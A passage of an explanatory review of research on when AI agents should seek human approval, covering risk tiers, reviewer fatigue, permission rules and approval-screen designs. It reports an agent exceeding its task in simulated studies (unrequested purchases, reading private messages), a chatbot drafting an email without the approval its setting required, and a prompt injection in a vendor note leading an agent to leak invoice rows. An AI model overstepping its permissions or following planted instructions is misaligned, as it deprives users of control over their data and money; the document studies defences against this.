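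The harness can also block the action. With the 13.6% approver, $86.40 of the original $100 risk remains after asking. If the action is worth only $50 to the user, blocking it is better than asking that approver about it. With the 90% approver, only $10 of risk remains, so asking is better.

Nobody knows these quantities precisely for a particular action, but possible losses range from seconds of work to a company's database, so rough estimates can settle many cases.

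### Tiers of reversibility and impact

A harness can usually identify the type of action an agent is proposing, even if it can't estimate p or c. Many designs therefore sort actions into tiers by how much they affect and how easily someone could reverse them. The tier approximates L, because the loss from a reversible mistake is mostly the effort of undoing it.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests logging low-risk navigation and checking it afterwards, but generally previewing or confirming high-impact actions before they run. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists emails to third parties, payments, changes to production databases and deployments to live systems as examples of irreversible actions. It argues that reviewing such actions afterwards is not enough if their permanence leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Six cybersecurity agencies from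 five countries issued joint guidance in May (announced in CISA, 2026). The guidance advises keeping meaningful human oversight over high-impact or irreversible actions, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

The top tier could be small. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 355,942 tool calls from 5,851 real coding sessions. Only 1,148 calls (0.3%), or about one every five sessions, matched patterns for irreversible commands such as forced pushes, hard resets and recursive deletes. Even if the patterns missed nine out of ten irreversible commands, a user would face only about two such requests per session. The patterns also catch some harmless commands, such as a recursive delete of old build files.

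Tiers based only on impact can still give the wrong answer because they leave out how likely the action is to be unwanted. The table shows this with invented figures, assuming a catch rate of 50% and a total cost of $3 per request.

| Action | Chance unwanted | Loss | Loss prevented by asking | Rule | Impact tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file under version control | 5% | $5 | $0.13 | Don't ask | Don't ask |
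| Delete colleagues' unmerged branches | 10% | $2,000 | $100 | Ask | Ask |
| Choose a shoe size the user never stated | 40% | $20 to return them | $4 | Ask | Don't ask |
| Run a nightly deployment that rarely goes wrong | 0.01% | $40,000 | $2 | Don't ask | Ask |

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports a real case similar to the shoe example. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, asked for confirmation before sensitive steps such as placing an order, but participants were frustrated when it chose among several valid options without consulting them. By the time an agent asks whether to place the order, the user may have to undo several choices she never saw.

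*Securing Computer-Use Agents* partly deals with this by also requiring confirmation when an action is ambiguous or outside the usual scope. The agent should still look up anything it can find itself. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) contrasts asking a shopper for her size, which she has not stated, with asking for a price that is already on the product page. Its measure of attention cost adds a penalty of 1 − v/10 to a question that a model rates v out of 10 for value, so an avoidable question gets a larger penalty than a useful one.

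The nightly deployment is harder. A team could use a standing rule to stop the requests, but only if it trusts the estimate of 0.01%. If a model supplies that estimate, the same misunderstanding that makes the action wrong may also make the model underestimate the risk. It therefore makes sense to always require approval for a fixed tier of actions with the largest potential losses, however low the model's estimate. For smaller losses, the harness can use an estimate of p, since a bad estimate can do only limited harm.

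### When more requests make a system less safe

Several papers treat attention as scarce, as the rule does with its term a. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) gives the example of a code reviewer who keeps rechecking a reliable module and so has less time for a fragile one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the stronger claim that overseeing agents weakens the abilities a person needs to oversee them.

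Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how this could affect safety. The simulation used 125 coding-agent actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. An automated guard gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. It allowed actions below a threshold and escalated the others, meaning that it sent them to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of catching a dangerous action, and it depends on how many requests have already arrived (the load):

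r(load) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − capacity))

The reviewer catches everything until the load reaches capacity, then loses two percentage points per request, down to a minimum of 20%. For a capacity of 25:

- At a load of 25, r = 1 − 0.02 × 0 = 1, or 100%.
- At a load of 50, r = 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, or 50%.
- At a load of 65, r = 1 − 0.02 × 40 = 0.2, or 20%.

If the guard escalates all 125 actions, the reviewer is at the minimum for nearly half of them. If it escalates too few, it lets dangerous actions through itself. Turan tried different thresholds and found the one that let through the smallest share of dangerous actions.

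| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No person reviewed any requests in this simulation. Turan assumed the shape of the decline rather than fitting it to data, and acknowledges that the main result follows from that assumption. The simulation does show that if reviewers tire this way, even a weak guard can improve safety by keeping some requests away from them.

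The figures themselves are unlikely to carry over to real use. Two-thirds of the actions counted as dangerous, whereas most real requests are harmless. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes at first and, even at its maximum fatigue level, does better than Anthropic's testers did early in a session. Sending fewer requests to people like those testers would save time but might prevent little harm, because they miss most bad requests even when fresh.

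Turan also tested whether reviewers agree on which actions are risky, using three personas played by a language model as the reviewers. Turan instructed them to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. The reported kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.52. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Personas with different attitudes to risk are bound to disagree, so the 0.52 is poor evidence of how much real reviewers would disagree.

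The simulation also covers an attacker who exploits the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, the attack has a 40% chance of success with only 50 routine actions. If the guard escalates 26%, the attack always fails until there are about 100 routine actions, because the reviewer is still within capacity. Its chance of success then rises to about 80% by 250.

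### Several agents and one approver

If one person oversees several agents, each request also delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies how such agents should divide their time between looking for missing information, continuing with other work and asking the person. It recommends that a central system coordinate their questions and count the attention each agent uses against it. Otherwise, an agent has no reason to hold back a minor question when another agent has an urgent one. Adding a task can even change which of two others the person should answer first.

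A simpler approach is to cap the number of questions, as *Ask Less, Ask Better* does with its interruption budgets. A cap is easy to enforce, but an agent might use its last question to ask about a shoe size and have none left when it reaches a payment. A harness that uses a cap should therefore exempt actions in the fixed top tier from it.

Asking fewer questions doesn't necessarily make better use of a person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* finds that agents should sometimes ask more often if they can withdraw a question after finding the answer themselves. An agent can ask early, keep searching, and spare the person the question if the search succeeds.

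The harness can also reduce the time lost while waiting for approval. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes pausing only the steps that depend on the held action's output, while independent work continues. When the person answers, the harness checks the paused steps again before running them, since circumstances may have changed. None of this helps if the request comes after an irreversible action because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, asking then only notifies the person.

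### Timing checks during a long task

An early mistake can spoil a long task even if no single action is dangerous. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies when an agent should pause for the user to check its progress.

Researchers first watched eight people use existing agents for tasks such as travel planning and image editing. Most people checked the result and, if it was wrong, went through the steps to find the first mistake, corrected the agent, and waited while it redid the work from that point. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

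Zhou and colleagues then built a model of the time this takes. Suppose the user last verified step i and will next check at step j. The expected time to finish the task is

time to confirm at j + P(no error) × best remaining time from j + Σ P(first error at m) × (diagnosis + correction + redoing m to j + best remaining time from m − 1)

where the sum covers each step m after i, up to and including j. The model starts at the end of the task and works backwards, choosing the next check that gives the shortest expected time from each step.

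An image-editing task shows the trade-off between redoing work and spending time on checks. The agent has a 91% chance of getting each of the 12 steps right, so it completes the whole task without an error only 32% of the time. Each step takes ten seconds. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and the user finds it at the end, the agent has to redo 11 steps, which takes 110 seconds. With a check after step 4, it has to redo only three steps, which takes 30 seconds. But every check takes time, even when there is no mistake to find.

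To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 228.86 seconds with checks where the model placed them, 13.54% less than the 264.70 seconds they took with one check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

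Six of each participant's seven tasks contained a planted error, so the saving would probably be smaller with a more reliable agent. The model also assumes that a user who checks always recognises a wrong result, but the eight people in the first study missed an error in five of 40 runs.

More importantly, the experiment measured how quickly people repaired mistakes, not whether they prevented harm. In the survey, 83% agreed that intermediate checks helped prevent harmful errors, but every mistake in the experiment could be fixed by redoing the work. In a 16-step simulation where each step is 99% reliable, the model schedules only one check, at the end. That is sensible for editing a picture, but if one of those steps could permanently destroy $10,000 of data, that step would have the same 1% chance of going wrong as the action in the first example, where asking a careful approver was clearly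 worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues suggest, as future work, mandatory checks for high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

### Per action, per plan or at checkpoints

Each way of asking can reveal different mistakes.

| What the person reviews | What they can catch | What they can miss | Demand on attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | A wrong command, target or amount | Harm from a series of steps that each look ordinary | A request at every step |
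| The plan | A misunderstood goal or an unwanted step | A wrong detail in a later tool call, or a departure from the plan | One longer review |
| Work at checkpoints | A mistake that later steps would build on | Harm done before the checkpoint | A few reviews of several steps each |

In Turan's example, an agent reads a secret, writes it to a public file and pushes the file to a server. Each step looks safe on its own, but someone who sees all three together has a better chance of noticing the leak. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level argument, such as a wrong account number that the agent fills in later.

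Plans give users an early chance to correct a misunderstanding, and users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 developers, describes how some of them draft plans with the agent or supply part of the solution before it starts. Agents left to work entirely alone often filled gaps in the instructions incorrectly.

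*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four oversight strategies in a study where 48 participants supervised agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how users delegated the work and how closely they were involved. The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how often users encountered problematic actions than on whether they could correct those actions once visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but users did not get better at intervening by as much. No strategy was best on every measure of user experience.

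In terms of the asking rule, planning seems to lower p, the chance that a later action is unwanted, more than it raises c, the chance that the user catches it. With 48 people and four strategies, the study could have been too small to detect a modest increase in c. If the pattern holds, a harness can safely ask about fewer routine actions after the user approves a plan, but its designers shouldn't assume that the user will be better at spotting unwanted actions. The harness should keep asking about actions that could cause very large losses, because even a small p can justify the request.

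Chen and colleagues also found that intervention depended on whether users could tell that a risky moment needed their judgement. More controls are of little use if users don't know when to use them, and watching the agent continuously doesn't solve this. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, people who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks, but they also became less aware of those designs. They had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, which were shown side by side.

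For "clean up old branches", the harness could combine these approaches. Suppose, as before, that 70% of people who type this mean only their local branches. Three of the 13 remote branches hold colleagues' work that the harness can't find anywhere else. If losing that work would cost $3,000, deleting all 13 without asking has an expected loss of $2,100. Asking an approver who catches 90% of bad requests would still leave an expected loss of $210, which is probably more than the tidying is worth. The harness should therefore remove those three branches from the proposal before it asks.

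The other ten would lose no code, so a wrong deletion might cost $20 to fix. Asking the same approver would prevent $12.60 of expected loss, enough to justify one short question about whether she meant the server as well. The agent can ask at the start and tidy her local branches while it waits, since she wanted that done either way.

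## Can people state what they want in advance as rules?

A user could avoid many approval requests by setting rules in advance. If she tells her agent never to publish anything in her name, the harness can block every public post, however tired she is when the agent proposes one. But standing rules in coding agents usually name tools or commands, which mean little to most people. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tests rules about consequences instead. The user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" separately for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each choice applies to every tool with that effect.

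To enforce such rules, a system has to work out what effects each tool has. For the paper, Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort tools by their names, descriptions and inputs. With simulated "never" rules on 120 tools, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in a blocked category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced the misses only to 11%, so even a firm rule would let some blocked tools through. Yan kept these errors out of the experiment by fixing each action's category beforehand.

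### A simulated day with an assistant

Yan preregistered the experiment, committing to its outcome measures and analysis before collecting data. Yan ran it in August 2026 with 113 American adults who did not work in software. Each participant supervised an assistant through one simulated day of sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing travel plans. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had requested.

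One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. A second group of 44 decided only on the actions that a model had escalated after an advance review. A third group of 35 set the four rules before the day began.

| | Approval of every action | Model review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

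After adjustment for the action and its order, the people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the model-review group, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions went ahead under every design, so the groups that blocked more overreach weren't simply refusing more of everything.

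Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone to enlarge it. Among the 94 people from the random stage, the gap between the rules group and the group that approved every action was 25.0 points, so the later recruits didn't create it, but only 16 of those 94 had set rules.

The rules saved only about 13 seconds on the first day compared with approving every action. Yan's totals imply that participants spent about 31 seconds setting rules and 98 seconds answering requests. If they used the same rules on a second day, without having to set them again, they would save about 45 seconds.

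### Most of the rules said "ask"

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule leaves the decision until the request arrives. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 went to the participants, who approved 133 of them (66.8%).

People chose "ask" partly because the categories were broad. A rule against all deletion would have stopped the assistant from removing a duplicate itinerary, which was one of the day's tasks. The few "never" rules people set blocked 11 required actions. But 23 of 35 people also chose "ask" for the private-information category, where every action was overreach. They couldn't have known that no task would need private information.

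People also hesitated to turn their own answers into rules. Before the day began, all participants answered two example questions in each category. In 22 cases, someone in the rules group answered "never" to both or "do it automatically" to both, but they set the matching rule in only 11 of those cases.

Yan concludes that an "ask" rule is not a neutral compromise between the other two choices, because its protection depends on a later decision that may be poor. An interface could make this clearer by showing examples of the requests the rule would produce.

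### Why did people with rules approve more?

The rules group had the highest approval rate for all seven overreach actions. The percentages in the last column cover only participants whose rule for that category was "ask".

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Model review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
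| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All requests | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Selection explains some of this. The people most opposed to an action could block it with a "never" rule, so they never received the request. For private messages, 17 of the 23 people who received the request (74%) approved it, and another two had an "allow" rule. The assistant therefore read the messages of 19 of the 35 participants (54%), compared with 35% in the group that approved every action. Selection accounts for about half of the gap between 74% and 35%. It can't explain the weaker overall protection in the group with rules, because the 39.6% in the first table already counts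 everyone.

Haste probably doesn't explain why people with rules were more permissive, since they took about nine seconds per request, while people asked to approve every action took about eight. Receiving fewer requests doesn't explain it by itself either, because the model-review group received even fewer and approved less. Perhaps people who had set rules felt that they had already protected themselves, but the experiment didn't test this. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, regardless of how much overreach they had let through.

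### Good escalation, weak refusal

The model-review group lets us test whether people refuse overreach more often when routine requests are filtered out, which Anthropic's experiment with professional testers could not do. The model escalated ten actions, including all seven overreach actions, so participants had reason to refuse most of the requests they saw. They still approved 142 of 308 overreach requests (46.1%), compared with 40.3% among people who had to answer all 18 requests. Filtering saved time, but there is no sign that it made people better at refusing overreach.

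The approval requests did not include the model's reason for escalating them. Participants knew only that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of. A request about a booking the user had asked for looked much like a request about a purchase she had not asked for.

If the model had blocked the actions it escalated, none of the seven overreaching actions would have run, but it would also have stopped three required actions, including the airport ride. Its perfect score on the overreaching actions is weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere, because it made only one decision on each.

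### A mistake or a change of mind?

Yan counts an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, even if the user wants it. Calling the airport to confirm a flight is a harmless favour, and nearly everyone accepted it. Someone who agrees to "Add $12 travel insurance" may simply like the idea. On this view, 46.1% is not an error rate, because asking lets people accept a helpful extra.

However, some approvals contradicted what people had just said. Participants in the rules group received 56 requests for overreach actions after answering "never" to the matching example questions. They approved 24 of these requests (43%), and 17 of the 35 participants approved at least one. Yan points out that participants may have reconsidered when they saw the particular case, and that the study can't show why they changed their answers.

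The wording may have contributed. The example question about private messages described them as something "you didn't ask it to touch", but the later request was only "Read your private messages", so participants had to remember that they hadn't asked for this. They were also role-playing with invented money and messages, so agreeing had no real consequences for them.

The distinction matters more for the timesheet than for the $12 insurance, because the user can't recover a deleted timesheet. A designer should want evidence that she had the task in mind when she agreed to delete it, even though her approval authorises the deletion.

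### The rules developers write

Developers who use Claude Code make the opposite choice. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic's wording is unclear about whether those are shares of all users, in which case almost every rule-writer has a rule this broad, or shares of rule-writers, in which case about half do.

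Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. It also found that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. These figures predate the switch to auto mode as the default.

Circumstances probably explain much of the contrast with Yan's participants, who set their rules before seeing any requests and then received about 11. A developer may face hundreds in a day, and often writes a rule to stop the requests. *Options, Not Clicks* reports a survey of 16 people who used agents, in which 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. Only three said they read prompts carefully.

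According to Anthropic's documentation, choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository. These rules are easy to get wrong. In Anthropic's syntax, "ls *" allows the command that lists files, but "ls*", without the space, also allows an unrelated program called lsof. One of Anthropic's sample rules, "npm run *", would allow "npm run analyze", the command that hid a data theft in the browser game.

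### Narrower rules

*Options, Not Clicks* describes ConLeash, a program that offers the user a choice of limits when it asks for approval. If an agent wants to search a sales folder, for example, the user can allow searches of that folder only. ConLeash describes each action by where its input comes from, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is and what effects it has. A later action runs without a request if it is no broader than an approved action in any of these respects, so a search of the whole home directory would prompt a new request.

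In a study of 16 people, participants chose "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting option covered an entire tool. ConLeash then let 41.9% of actions run under permissions participants had already given. People seem more willing to give permission in advance when they can see what it covers.

They could also write firm prohibitions for a task in front of them, such as "never send the w2 file to others" (a W-2 is an American tax form). ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of 48 such rules, and the failures came from vague ones like "don't touch my photos". The study told participants to write these rules, so it doesn't show whether people would write them unprompted. These participants also knew the task and the file, while Yan's had to decide about all private information for a day they hadn't seen.

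The researchers also replayed 50 real agent sessions in which they had labelled 291 actions as going beyond what the user had already approved. Permission for a whole tool caught none of them, because once a user grants it, the tool never triggers another request. ConLeash caught 278. The comparison favours ConLeash because the labels use its own definition of a boundary, and an action can cross such a boundary and still be something the user wants.

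### What permission systems let users say

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed ways for users to set permissions. Each proposal pursued at least one of three common aims: little effort for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. None fully achieved all three. The aims conflict because rules in ordinary language are easy to write but usually need a model to interpret them, and models can be inconsistent.

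People also need to correct their rules. Only six of the 21 systems clearly allowed users to change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Two other systems updated their rules from users' answers and gave users no way to prevent or reverse those updates.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. These mostly offered a choice between frequent requests and review by a model that users could barely control. When the researchers set a tool in Anthropic's Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", Claude still created an email draft without asking, and said it had inferred permission from their instructions. That may have been a fair reading of what they wanted, but under that setting Claude should have asked first. These products change quickly, so the faults may no longer exist.

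### Learning rules from past decisions

Another approach is to predict a user's answers so that she doesn't have to write rules. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an imagined assistant could share with various tools. A language model predicted new answers with 85.1% accuracy when given each person's earlier answers and predictions based on people who had answered similarly.

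People had agreed to share in 69.3% of the test cases, so a program that always said yes would be right that often, which makes the model's accuracy less impressive than it sounds. With no earlier answers to learn from, the model scored 66.9%. Even with the full history, it granted 15.2% of the requests that people would have refused. It was right 94.4% of the time when it was confident, but it was confident on only about a quarter of requests.

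The test also left out cases where people wanted to decide each time. Wu, Yang and colleagues used only the answers "always share" and "never share", which made up about 45% of responses about data the task needed. In most of the other responses, people asked the assistant to check again next time, much like the "ask" rules in Yan's experiment. A model can also learn people's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed a task needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time, and a model that predicted this would count as accurate.

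*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) applies the idea to coding, with an agent that learns from its user's approvals, denials and corrections when to check in. After a user approves changes to a file five times, the agent is less likely to ask about that file again. Users can inspect and revoke what it has learned. Firm prohibitions are kept separate, so repeated approvals can't weaken them.

In a small test with invented users, Hedwig asked a cautious user about all four changes that needed review, while Claude Code, with the same preferences in its instructions, asked about two. For a permissive user, Hedwig asked four needless questions and Claude Code asked none. Because the users were invented, the test couldn't show what Hedwig would learn from a real person who had stopped reading its requests.

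### Is repeated approval evidence of preference?

In Hedwig's test, an approval rate of 90% or more also triggered a preference for fewer check-ins. The careful and careless approvers in the earlier example would both trigger it because each approved 97% of requests, even though the careful approver caught 90% of bad requests and the careless one caught 15%.

The same numbers show how much each approval reveals. Let c again be the catch rate and f the share of good requests that a person refuses. An approval multiplies the odds that she wants the action by

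(1 − f) / (1 − c)

This ratio is about 9.9 for the careful approver and 1.14 for the careless one. Starting from even odds, five approvals from the careless approver would raise the odds only to about two to one. She would have to approve about 17 times to provide as much evidence as one approval from the careful approver. Even that overstates the evidence from her approvals, because it treats each click as a separate decision when she is clicking out of habit.

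A refusal is more informative than an approval, and it multiplies the odds that the action is unwanted by c / f, which is about 74 for the careful approver and about 5 for the careless one. A system that learns from its user should therefore become stricter quickly after a refusal and relax slowly after approvals. It also has to find out what the user meant by refusing. Salerno and colleagues distinguish between refusing to let an agent read a password file and ruling out any approach that needs the password.

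Learning how far an approval should extend is just as hard. Janus, a project of the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, includes an assistant that turns one decision into a broader rule. Yan notes that in Janus's tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case might not fit a later one.

A safer way to use past approvals is to suggest a rule and let the user decide. In Yan's example, a user keeps approving messages to one person, and the system could offer to allow those messages while still asking about new recipients. This would suit the 56.1% of practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues who wanted finer controls, though 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to answer each time. But the suggestion is itself an approval request, and a user in a hurry may accept it just to dismiss it. The harness should make the offer after the task is finished, so that the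 user gains nothing by agreeing quickly.

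## What must the request show?

Even with standing rules, many decisions depend on what the user reads in the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* begins with an approval request that looks harmless. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

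The agent has permission to use the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. An approver who opened the file would see invoice rows, which auditors often need. Sending them is wrong here only because of a restriction the user wrote at the start, which appears in neither the command nor the file. To refuse for the right reason, the approver has to connect what the user allowed with how the agent made the file and where it would be sent.

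The paper calls this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as sending a file to a prohibited recipient, is evident from the action itself. A check on recipients would stop that but let report.csv through.

### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

The researchers designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, around four principles.

| Principle | What the screen shows in the invoice case |
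|---|---|
| Quote the user's restriction | "Summary totals only", in her own words |
| Show the exact action | The email tool, report.csv and the auditor, as software recorded them |
| State the combined consequence | The agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and sending it would give those rows to the auditor |
| Make each claim checkable | Links to the recorded events behind the statement, and a note of any gaps in the record |

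Because the restriction is on the screen, the approver doesn't have to remember it. With the combined statement, she doesn't have to work out which of a dozen earlier steps matter, and she can check the statement through the links. The screen doesn't state that the email would break her restriction, so she has to compare the two herself.

The facts come from a recorder that logs the agent's tool calls and their effects, and never uses the agent's own account of its work. From this log, a tracker builds a lineage graph, which links each file to the files it came from, the places the agent copied it to and the people who received access. If the agent writes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the ancestry L of the new file includes the ancestry of every input:

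L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

This rule is deliberately cautious. If the agent builds report.csv from the invoices and a list of supplier names, the tracker keeps both as ancestors, even if no supplier's name ends up in the file.

The file's ancestry alone can't settle the invoice case, because a correct file of totals also comes from the raw rows. The log must therefore record what the agent did with those rows. In the paper's example, one recorded event is selecting raw rows, which is different from adding them up.

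A monitor then compares the effect of the proposed action with the user's restriction. It returns "unknown" if the record is incomplete for this action, "violation" if the record is complete and the effect breaks the restriction, and "allowed" otherwise.

Because the monitor checks completeness first, it never treats a gap in the record as permission. For example, if the agent made report.csv with a program the recorder couldn't follow, the monitor shouldn't assume that the program added up the rows. "Allowed" also has a narrow meaning. If the user had forgotten to mention totals, the monitor would allow the agent to send every row.

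### The experiment with four screens

The researchers tested the ledger on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each participant used one of four screens to make 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's restrictions. The workload scores come from a standard NASA questionnaire, on which a higher score means a more demanding task.

| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | Legitimate requests approved (of 120) | Median time | Workload |
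|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A short description of the action | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact action | Also the exact arguments of the tool call | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | Also the restriction and every earlier event, in time order | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, arranged by the four principles | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

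Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The share of unsafe requests that people approved was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional screen. The ledger contained the same facts as the log, so any further improvement must come from how they were arranged. That improvement was 8.3 points, or 7.9 after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and scenarios. The 95% credible interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction in unsafe approvals to a 3.8-point increase. The researchers hadn't preregistered the analysis and describe it as exploratory.

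People decided about 5.4 seconds faster with the ledger than with the log (interval 0.1 to 11.0), which was the ledger's clearest advantage. They also answered more questions about the situation correctly with the ledger, 81.7% against 76.7%, but that difference could be due to chance.

The log added the restriction and the history together, so the experiment can't show how much each one helped. This matters to designers because quoting the restriction takes almost no work, while recording the history of every file requires new software. The quotation may also help less when someone is supervising her own agent, because she typed "summary totals only" herself and may remember it, whereas the participants were reviewing invented scenarios.

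People took twice as long with the ledger as with the conventional screen and refused seven more legitimate requests out of 120. If only 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people approved each kind at the rates in the table, replacing the conventional screen with the ledger would stop about three more unsafe requests. People would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and spend nearly five more hours reading. The real rates would probably differ, because people are less attentive when they rarely see an unsafe request. Even so, a screen this detailed seems best kept for the few requests with a lot at stake.

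The ledger also didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests whether they saw the ledger or the log. If an agent copies rows to a worksheet, the worksheet to a draft and the draft to a report, a single sentence may leave out too much. The researchers suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account for these cases, but they haven't tested either.

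### Can software find the violation?

The researchers assumed in the experiment that the consequence statements were correct, and tested the monitor separately on 240 scripted requests. Of the 120 violations, it flagged 107 (89.2%), returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. It wrongly flagged five of the 120 legitimate requests and returned "unknown" for two. It flagged 38 of the 40 local violations, but only 69 of the 80 cumulative ones (86.2%).

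The monitor's detection of cumulative violations fell to 60.0% without the lineage links, and to 37.5% without the comparison with the user's restriction. Removing that comparison also tripled false alarms, from five to 15. General warnings about sensitive actions are therefore a poor substitute for checking what this user asked for. When part of the log was missing, the monitor flagged only 63.8% of the cumulative violations.

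A harness that blocked both violations and unknowns would have stopped 113 of the 120 violations and 7 of the 120 legitimate requests. People using the ledger refused 91 of 120 unsafe requests and 17 of 120 legitimate ones. The two tests used different requests, so the comparison is rough, but the software seems at least as good as people at this job. The user has already written down the limit, "summary totals only", so once software can tell rows from totals, enforcing that limit is a sanity check.

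The researchers also used the monitor to block actions by two small open models. Without the monitor, the models carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacked runs. Blocking reduced those counts to six and seven, but each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. Current agents are much more capable than these models and may follow planted instructions less often, which would give the monitor fewer forbidden actions to block.

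So in the invoice case, the harness should refuse the email and tell the agent why. Asking the user is more useful when the verdict is "unknown". In the test with part of the log missing, blocking every unknown case reduced the share of legitimate runs that agents completed to 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending unknown cases to a person, with a statement of what evidence is missing.

### Clearer evidence and false confidence

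A better summary can make people more confident in a decision without improving the decision. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary trace, a long record of its plans, actions and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's price, so it estimated one, and only three participants noticed. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price.

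The second study compared three shorter summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with citations, and a specification that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. The study used different tasks for each summary type, so the ranking is uncertain. But when people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable, which is a reason not to fill an approval request with a tidy account of the agent's steps.

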